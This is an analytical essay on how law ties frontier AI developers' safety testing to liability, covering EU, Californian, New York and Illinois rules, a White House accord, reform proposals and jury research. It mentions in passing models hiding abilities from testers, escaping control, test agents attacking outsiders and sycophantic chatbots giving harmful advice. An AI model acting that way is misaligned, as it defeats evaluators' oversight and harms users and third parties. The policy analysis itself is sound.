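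- **Elicitation.** Testers must use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the chance that they miss an ability or that the model hides it. At a minimum, they must match what realistic attackers could do and the tools that ordinary users will have.
- **External evaluation.** Qualified independent evaluators must test the model too, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable.

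The elicitation rule would help a court decide whether a test was thorough enough. If criminals routinely add tools and fine-tune models, a signatory that used only plain prompts has fallen short of the Code. Under the rule on incidents, a signatory can hardly claim that it had no reason to study what a competitor's agents had done.

A company can use its compliance with the Code to show the Commission that it has met Article 55. Once European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard for these models, a company that complies with it will be presumed to conform with the Act. But the Act leaves people's existing rights to compensation in place. Many injuries, such as one user's bromide poisoning, also fit poorly with its focus on systemic risk. Under Directive 2024/2853, breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that a product was defective, but obeying the rule does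 not create a presumption that it wasn't.

In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume that a provider's breach of certain duties of care caused the AI system's output. Kierans and colleagues note that the proposal had been abandoned by early 2025. The effect of a breach of Article 55 in a negligence suit therefore depends on national law. German law, for example, makes a person liable for breaking a statute that protects others, but lawyers can argue either way about whether Article 55 protects individuals or only the public as a whole.

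### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws mostly require disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, was the first of three similar statutes. Their main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European figure. Such a company must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it uses the results when deciding whether to release a model, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each new model.

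None of the three statutes requires a particular test, pass mark or level of elicitation. But a company must comply with its own framework, so the framework determines how much testing the law requires. For example, a company that uses only plain prompts in its biology tests breaks the law if it promised to fine-tune each model for those tests, but not if it promised only plain prompts.

The statutes also cover only catastrophic risk, defined as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, an attack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The California text does not explain what makes such a risk foreseeable, and a company may not be able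 to tell whether a risk is foreseeable until it runs the tests. Most of the injuries in lawsuits against AI companies so far, such as one user's delusions or suicide, are far below these thresholds.

California's legislators considered a stronger check, requiring independent audits starting in 2030, but dropped it to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omits this prohibition and takes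 effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's framework and reporting rules and examines its internal controls, but does not have to test the model. An auditor could therefore find that the company skipped a test it had promised, but might not assess whether the promised tests were any good. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit rules on 1 January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that auditors still have to build the expertise they need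 before 2028.

Only the state attorneys general can sue for penalties under these laws. The New York and Illinois laws expressly deny a private right of action. California's does not, as Wilson Sonsini notes, but nothing in its text gives injured members of the public a right to sue. All three statutes preserve existing legal claims, so an injured person can still sue for negligence and use the company's published framework and test summaries as evidence.

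Negligence per se would be much harder to establish. A developer could argue that the legislature wanted transparency about catastrophes, so a user who followed bad medical advice, like the owner of the drowned sheep, suffered a harm the statute was not meant to prevent. It could also argue that most of the duties are too general to breach in a definite way, and that applying the doctrine would bring back the private suits that New York and Illinois ruled out. These arguments are strong against a single user's claim but weaker if an autonomous cyberattack injures hundreds of people after the developer skipped a specific test in its own framework. The victims could reply that the statute addresses this type of harm and that they are bringing an ordinary negligence claim, which the statute preserves.

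The Illinois audits may also help plaintiffs indirectly. The Act lets a developer redact the report it publishes and the copies it gives to state officials, but the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. A court hearing an injury case could order the developer to produce that copy, with limits on who may read it.

All three laws also contain a safe harbour for companies that follow an equivalent federal rule. In California and New York, the safe harbour covers only incident reporting, while in Illinois the federal rule would also have to match the state's requirements for risk assessment and audits. The safe harbours protect companies from penalties under the state law, but not from negligence suits.

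### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary safety accord. According to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, including monitoring of what models can do. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds oversight by company boards.

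The companies' "morally binding" commitments are not legally binding, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn them into regulation. For now, the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules about who may do this work, but the question is fair while the companies choose their own auditors.

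Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force in the United States because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable. This is true only in the sense that a jury may hear about the standards. An injured person could cite the accord to show that six leading companies thought outside audits were practical. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it would have to explain why. But American courts rarely treat even detailed technical standards as decisive, and broad promises about controls are likely to carry less weight.

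The position in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Measure | Status | Does it require testing? | Who checks | Can an injured person rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025 | Yes, to the state of the art | European Commission | As evidence, and perhaps through national law |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only as the developer's framework provides | Attorney general | As evidence; no express right to sue |
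| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Only as the developer's framework provides | A new state office and the attorney general | As evidence; statute denies a right to sue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 | Only as the developer's framework provides | Outside auditor and attorney general | As evidence; statute denies a right to sue |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies promise to monitor capabilities | Auditors the companies hire | As evidence only |

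### Presuming that AI behaviour is unpredictable

Several proposals would connect testing to civil liability more directly. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour, while the companies that could learn to predict it have little incentive to try. Rane proposes that courts presume AI behaviour differs from human behaviour and is less predictable. A developer could rebut the presumption with published analyses of how its model behaves, independent tests on a representative sample of real uses, and data and code that outsiders can verify, confidentially if necessary. A model would also need another review before anyone used it for a new purpose.

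Rane intends a presumption of unpredictability to protect users from blame for failing to foresee what a model would do, and to leave developers that have not tested "fully exposed" to litigation. But the presumption could easily help those developers instead, because defendants in negligence cases usually want to show that nobody could have predicted the harm, and the presumption would seem to concede this. A legislature that adopted the idea would have to state the intended effect, for example by making courts treat a harm as foreseeable to the developer unless the developer proves that it tested adequately.

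The main objection is that the proposal could give false reassurance. Rane wants developers to lay out the "full scope" of a model's behaviour, but no set of tests can do this, because rare behaviours may not appear even in large samples. A developer could publish a long, honest report, rebut the presumption, and so gain an advantage in a case about a danger it never looked for.

Rane would let courts decide what counts as good evaluation as the methods change. Courts would consider whether the sample matched real use, who supplied the test data and whether the company had hidden bad results. That should help them catch a rigged test, but it would help less with an honest test that missed something. It would be safer to let a report rebut the presumption only for the kinds of harm it covered. The maker of the household agent then could not rely on tests of its programming to answer a claim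 about break-ins.

Rane also writes, mistakenly, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the tests they run to find out how their models could go wrong. Their system cards include many results from these tests. But outsiders often cannot check the data and code behind the results, so this part of the proposal would still be useful.

A second presumption, that nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously harm people, is harder to defend. It would cover much of medicine and transport, where going without a useful system can also lead to deaths. Developers could rebut this presumption too, but they would bear the burden of proof even where the existing alternative was more dangerous.

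### Treating frontier models as products

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a 2026 model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It would class the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, which would remove the dispute about whether product liability law applies at all. The bill would treat harmful outputs as the product of the model "without regard to whether the specific output was foreseen by any person". It would also prevent developers from using the model's autonomy or unexpected behaviour as a defence.

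Foreseeability would still matter under the bill, because courts would continue to apply their state's existing rules on defects. Where those rules require a foreseeable risk, an injured person would need to prove one, but could describe it in general terms, without specifying the exact output. A developer could no longer win simply because nobody expected its chatbot to name sodium bromide, though it could still argue that the general kind of danger was unforeseeable.

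The bill would require courts to consider whether the developer's testing before release was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. Relevant factors include whether the developer tested for dangerous capabilities, had independent experts try to break the safeguards, tested the model in fields where people will foreseeably use it, and tested it again after a significant change. The developer would have to keep its records for at least six years. If it failed to produce them, the court could infer that they were unfavourable. Compliance with regulations or voluntary standards would not by itself defeat a claim.

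This would go further than *Vassallo*, in which inadequate testing was not a separate ground for liability. Two identical models could fare differently in court because one company tested more thoroughly, and a judge who followed *Sullivan* would object that the claim should be about the product, not the manufacturer's conduct. The Institute answers in the bill's findings that developers have almost exclusive access to design choices and evaluation results, and so are in the best position to prevent harm. That is a good reason to make developers keep and disclose records, but a weaker reason to call a model defective because its developer did not run a test that would have found nothing.

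Another objection is that a list of good practices in a statute can become outdated. The bill favours testing control mechanisms "under realistic operational conditions, rather than only in laboratory or sandbox settings". After the UK AI Security Institute's test agents attacked outsiders in July 2026, a careful tester might prefer an isolated simulation. Supporters can reply that the list is not exhaustive, and that courts would apply it in light of the state of the art at the time. But under the bill, following the state of the art does not rule out a defect if the model "fell short of" the listed practices. A developer that departed from the list for good reasons would therefore have to persuade the court that its testing was still reasonable.

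### Verification in exchange for legal protection

Other reformers would offer developers protection if outside experts approved their work. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organisations, argues that lawsuits set standards too late and leave them to people without expertise. A juror might have to decide whether a company chose the right evaluations ten years earlier, when the field was new, and by then the answer would be of little use to other companies deciding what to do next. Fathom wants experts to keep the standard of care up to date and give companies a clear way to meet it in advance. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed legal protection for developers that private bodies had certified.

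The protection could also be partial. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous standards and documentation under a federal certification scheme. They acknowledge that a cap does not limit the damage an accident can do. Victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above the cap.

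Critics of verification worry most about capture, because a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one if developers choose and pay their verifiers. Rane raises a similar concern about companies that set their own safety standards, and cites Boeing as an example. Supporters can answer that a government would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of any whose approvals proved unreliable. Rules like those in Illinois on fees and financial interests would also help. Still, the government would need its own experts to notice a lenient verifier before an accident, and a developer would gain as much legal protection from a lenient verifier's certificate as from a strict one's.

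Fathom is right that the result of one trial may be of little technical use by the time it arrives. But lawsuits can expose dangers that experts did not think to test for, as the claims about sycophantic chatbots have done, so ending such suits would remove one source of information that verifiers need. Fathom accepts that any reform must preserve plaintiffs' access to the courts and let courts continue to develop the law. Those conditions favour a rebuttable presumption of care over complete immunity.

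In the household example, suppose a licensed verifier had approved the agent using a protocol that never gave it a blocked task, although researchers had published a suitable test six months earlier. The father's negligence claim would fail under complete immunity, but under a rebuttable presumption he could use the published test to argue that the protocol was out of date and that a reasonable company would have known it.

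## Whether liability punishes companies that look for risks

Rules that make testing relevant in court also influence what companies choose to find out. Ramakrishnan argues that developers have a reason not to look for risks, and not to disclose the ones they find, because an injured person's lawyer may later use the test records against them. A test report can help a plaintiff prove that the model was capable of causing the injury and that the developer knew it. Proof of knowledge can also lead to punitive damages.

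The developer can cite the same report as evidence of care, but it must decide whether to test without knowing which use will matter more. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is worse for AI than for most dangerous products. Regulators can demand information from American makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods, but society relies largely on AI companies to discover what their own models can do.

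Even so, developers publish a good deal that could hurt them in court, including accounts of their own agents misbehaving. Fear of lawsuits is clearly not their only influence. But outsiders cannot count the tests a company decided not to run, so what it publishes is poor evidence of how much liability deters testing.

### The earlier argument about toxic chemicals

In 1997 two law professors, Margaret Berger and Wendy Wagner, separately made the same argument about toxic products. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to produce research showing that the chemical can cause it, and the manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, calls the result "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge". A company can generally avoid liability by doing no research, because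 nobody else is likely to do it. If the company does some, it may supply the proof that plaintiffs lack, and even an exemplary research programme does not reliably protect it.

Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. This fits the argument but does not prove it, since companies might have skipped testing anyway to save money. Wagner attributes the lack of research partly to liability rules and partly to market and regulatory failures.

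Berger proposed that victims no longer have to prove causation. Pierce explains in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts* that a plaintiff would win by showing exposure to the substance, an injury of a type it might cause, and the company's failure to test or warn adequately. The company could avoid liability only by proving that the substance could not have caused the injury or that something else did. Managers, directors and shareholders would face unlimited personal liability. Wagner's plan was similar, but would give immunity to a manufacturer that had run a comprehensive set of tests and found its product safe.

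Pierce accepts that the existing rules deter testing but thinks these reforms would do more harm. Courts would have to decide how much testing is adequate, and Pierce doubts that they can. The cheapest useful test of a chemical cost less than $10,000, while getting a new drug approved cost an estimated $231 million on average, including research and failed drugs. Many courts had found even the tests required for drug approval insufficient. In Pierce's example, a man with cancer sues the makers of the orange juice and coffee he drinks, both of which naturally contain substances that cause cancer in animals. Neither company could prove that its drink was harmless. An AI developer would be in the same position if anyone who became depressed after using a chatbot could win damages unless the developer proved that the chatbot hadn't caused the depression.

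Ignorance probably protects AI developers less than it protected chemical companies. Chatbot conversations usually leave a transcript, and if the model is still available, the plaintiff's expert can test it without relying on the developer's results. AI cases are more like chemical cases when nobody kept a log, or when the parties dispute whether a conversation caused a mental illness that has many possible causes.

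### When a $1 million test is worth running

Suppose a test costs $1 million. There is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw the test would reveal. Fixing the flaw costs $4 million, and leaving it unfixed creates a 50% chance of $200 million in harm. A company that tests and fixes any flaw it finds expects to spend

$1 million + 10% × $4 million = $1.4 million

If only known risks create liability, not testing costs the company nothing. It saves $1.4 million by staying ignorant, while the public bears an expected loss of

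10% × 50% × $200 million = $10 million

If the law treats the company as knowing what a reasonable test would have found, as comment m does, the company must pay the $10 million. In that case, testing saves it $8.6 million.

This result assumes that a court will certainly consider the test reasonable. In practice, the court may think the test was too new or too expensive, and the plaintiff may never sue or may fail to prove that the test would have revealed the flaw. If w is the chance that the company has to pay for harm from a flaw it did not look for, not testing costs $10 million × w. Testing is cheaper only if w exceeds 14%. If there is a 40% chance that the court accepts the test as reasonable and then a 30% chance that the plaintiff proves everything else, w is 12%, so not testing costs $1.2 million and the company does better by skipping the test.

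The margin is much smaller for a rarer flaw. If the chance of a flaw is 2%, testing costs $1.08 million and the expected harm is $2 million. Society still gains from the test, but the company gains only if w exceeds 54%. An unsettled standard therefore most strongly discourages tests whose benefits only modestly exceed their costs.

The test report can also make the company worse off. Suppose the fix reduces the chance of harm from 50% to 5%, and a jury that saw the report would add $200 million in punitive damages to the $200 million in compensation. Testing now costs

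$1 million + 10% × ($4 million + 5% × $400 million) = $3.4 million

Testing is then worthwhile for the company only if w exceeds 34%. A duty to test is much less effective if juries punish companies for what their tests reveal.

### Why strict liability may not solve the problem

Strict liability seems to remove the advantage of ignorance, because the company pays whether or not it knew of the flaw. In the example, if the cause of the harm is obvious, not testing costs the company the full $10 million, so it tests. Wagner notes that the economist Steven Shavell reached a similar conclusion, but objects that it assumes victims can get the information they need elsewhere. If plaintiffs could prove the cause only 10% of the time without the company's own report, not testing would cost $1 million on average, and the company would again skip the test.

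Ramakrishnan raises this problem for models that anyone can download. The victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to show which model the attacker used, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep logs. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the more traceable release, but negligence law gives it some, because a court may find it careless to choose the riskier release without good grounds.

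Even under strict liability, evidence that a company knew of a risk could also increase what it pays, since such evidence can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would do too much harm, because compensation alone can be too weak a deterrent. Strict liability is therefore more promising where the cause of harm is easy to prove than where the developer's tests are the main evidence of the cause.

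### Judging a precaution after the flood

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether people judge a decision about safety more harshly after an accident. They played a 30-minute recording with slides to 76 Stanford undergraduates. Some heard a planning hearing about whether a city should employ someone to watch its new drawbridge through the winter. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so the students had to recommend hiring one if they put the yearly chance of a flood above 10%. This rule is Hand's formula, with the students estimating the probability.

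The other students heard nearly the same evidence at a trial. The city had not hired an operator, and a flood had damaged a bakery. The students had to judge the chance of a flood using only the information available when the city made its decision, and find the city responsible if that chance exceeded 10%.

Of the students at the hearing, 24% (6 of 25) would have hired the operator, while 57% of the trial group (29 of 51), who knew about the flood, held the city responsible. The judge had warned roughly half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. This made almost no difference, as 56% of them held the city responsible, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning.

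The design probably made the gap larger than it would be in many trials. A witness said the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, so a small change in the estimated risk could reverse a student's decision. Nobody told the students in the trial that the plaintiff had the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledge that the students at the hearing may have underestimated a danger that had not yet happened. But later experiments, some as recent as 2021, have also found that people who know about a bad outcome consider it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent. The effect tends to be larger when the harm is more severe.

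Hindsight bias hurts companies whether or not they test. If a developer saw a dangerous behaviour once in 10,000 trials and reasonably accepted the risk, jurors who know that someone died may think the risk was plainly too high. If the developer never ran the test, they may think any sensible company would have run it. The second reaction raises w and makes testing more attractive, so hindsight bias does not necessarily discourage testing unless jurors also penalise a company for having studied the risk.

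### Companies that put a price on safety

Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) tested whether jurors penalize companies for looking for risks, in an experiment with 489 people eligible for jury service. They read about a carmaker that had not installed a safer electrical system, which would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the participants decided whether to add punitive damages.

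The versions differed in whether the company had compared the cost of the change with the value of the lives it would save. One company used the compensation figure of $800,000 a life, and another used the $3 million that the federal road-safety agency then used. By either figure the change was not worth making, since it cost $4 million for each life saved. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, summarises these results together with those of a 2002 sequel, in which 206 people read the last two versions below:

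| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Ignored an employee's analysis | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

Viscusi suggests that the $3 million figure became a starting point that people felt they had to exceed. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the results but doubts that they show hindsight bias. Everyone in the experiment knew about the deaths, and there is no evidence that people who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely than the others did. They may instead have objected to a company that weighed lives against money.

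Every company in the experiment left the danger in place, and none looked for a flaw and fixed it. The results are therefore good evidence that jurors dislike a document that trades deaths for money, but weak evidence that they would punish an AI developer for running a capability evaluation. A system card that reports a 2% success rate does not put a price on anyone's life. An internal memo that estimated how many users a safeguard would save, and then rejected the safeguard as too expensive, would be much closer to Viscusi's scenarios. Hand's formula for negligence requires roughly that comparison of harm and cost, so a company could provoke a jury by writing it down.

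A verdict against General Motors shows why it is hard to tell from real cases whether juries punish a company for analyzing a risk or for failing to fix it. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered the company to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over severe burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu, though the judge later reduced this to about $1.1 billion. A company memo had valued each life at $200,000. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car, about four times the benefit at that value. Viscusi calculates that at $7 million a life, the benefit would have been about $77 a car. The jurors disliked the calculation, but they also had a sound reason to think General Motors should have moved the tank.

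Viscusi thinks such verdicts taught carmakers to stop studying safety systematically. General Motors later sold cars with a faulty ignition switch that caused at least 13 deaths. The company's own 315-page investigation report mentioned no safety study of the switch, and the company had told officials to avoid words such as "defect". This history fits Viscusi's explanation, but ordinary reluctance to spend money or hear bad news could have had the same effect.

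### From mock juries to real trials

MacCoun points out that simulations can show a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. Most of the participants also decided alone, while real jurors deliberate. According to MacCoun, groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals. But *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of a book based on about twenty experiments, reports that deliberation made punitive awards larger and more variable. Deliberation might therefore improve the decision about fault while making the punishment worse.

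Replacing juries with judges may not help much. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jury-eligible citizens. But Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes related evidence from Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie. According to MacCoun, Lempert's view is that judges and jurors showed roughly comparable hindsight bias after allowing for differences in how the researchers tested them.

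Evidence from real verdicts is also mixed. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, identified 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million and found that juries had made 95% of them. In data from 1996, juries were also more likely than judges to award punitive damages, though some of this difference may come from the kinds of case that lawyers take to juries. Multinational Monitor (1999) quotes an estimate by the legal scholar David Luban that only about 3% of plaintiffs' jury victories end in punitive damages, far below the 85% in Viscusi's experiment. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most real cases do not involve a company that knowingly left a deadly design in place. For the same reason, the 85% does not show how likely a typical losing defendant is to face punitive damages.

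Few tort cases reach a jury. *Nuclear Fizzle*, a report by the campaign group Center for Justice & Democracy, puts the share at no more than 1.59% in any of the states covered in 2020, and 1.79% in 2021. Juries still influence many more cases, because lawyers base settlements on what they think a jury would do. Lawyers may overestimate awards, since *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* notes that both news coverage and the publications that report verdicts favour large ones. An executive who reads about a $4.8 billion verdict may therefore cut back on written analysis even if the average jury would not have punished the company for it.

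### Changing the incentive to test

A legal duty to test gives a company a reason to test before anyone is hurt. In the original example, a $3 million fine would outweigh the $1.4 million cost of testing if a regulator caught at least half of the companies that skipped the test. A missing report is easy to notice, and the regulator would not have to prove that skipping the test injured anyone. But a company worried about liability could meet the duty with a weak test, which costs little and is unlikely to produce damaging evidence. The duty therefore has to cover elicitation, as the European code of practice does.

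Ramakrishnan suggests penalties that legislatures could consider. Developers that lose a suit could owe extra damages if they had not properly investigated and disclosed the incident, or had not employed independent evaluators. Directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had used no such evaluators. But these penalties apply only to a developer that was at fault and caused harm, so they do little if the missing test would have been the victim's main evidence. Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks and let independent parties check their work.

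Outside evaluators can partly separate the decision about how hard to look for risks from liability for the risks found, but only if they can choose their own tests and publish the results. A developer that picks its evaluator and sets the scope of testing can still avoid tests that might reveal unwelcome risks.

Lawmakers could instead keep some internal analysis out of court, which existing rules do only in part. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected employees' communications with company lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a developer could not hide a test result by sending it to its lawyers. Federal courts also generally exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence or a defect, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused similar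 protection for routine safety reviews carried out before an accident, doubting that companies would stop doing them just because plaintiffs might see them.

Viscusi proposes a limited privilege for companies' risk analyses. A plaintiff could not introduce an analysis as evidence if it followed the federal government's method, used the government's value for preventing a death ($9.1 million in 2015), and found that the safety measure cost more than it was worth. The company could still introduce the analysis in its own defense. The privilege would not apply if the analysis found the measure worthwhile and the company rejected it anyway.

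This proposal would be hard to apply to AI, because regulators have not settled on a method for estimating a model's risks and benefits. It also lets a company decide whether the jury sees an analysis that supports the company's case. A privilege for test results would be worse, since those results are often the best evidence of what a developer foresaw. A company would also have less reason to spend $4 million on a fix if nobody else could see its findings. If legislators want any privilege, they could limit it to the comparison of lives and costs, which seems to have upset Viscusi's participants, and keep the test results available to plaintiffs.

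Dated records avoid this loss of evidence. Before release, a developer can write down which tests it ran, how hard it tried to elicit each ability, what it found, how likely it thought the harm was and why it decided to launch. The record prevents either side from inventing a more convenient account later. If it shows that earlier tests led to real safeguards, it may also help with a jury. In Viscusi's sequel, support for punitive damages was lowest when participants were told that analyses had improved other safety features, but the drop from 85% to 76% could be chance, since each group had only about 100 people.

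Records alone will not remove hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski gave students a memorandum, written before the flood, that discussed the danger and recommended considering an operator. The students' decisions still differed greatly depending on whether they knew about the flood. Other researchers have reduced the bias by making people write down why events might have turned out differently, and Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that requires jurors to do this. Another suggestion is to have jurors judge the precaution before they learn of the harm, but they can guess from the trial itself that something went wrong.

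It would be easier to keep the outcome from an expert. A court or one of the parties could give an independent evaluator the developer's dated record without saying what happened, then ask how serious the risk looked and what further tests the evaluator would have required. The lawyers could still challenge the evaluator's judgment, but they couldn't argue that knowing about the injury had influenced it.
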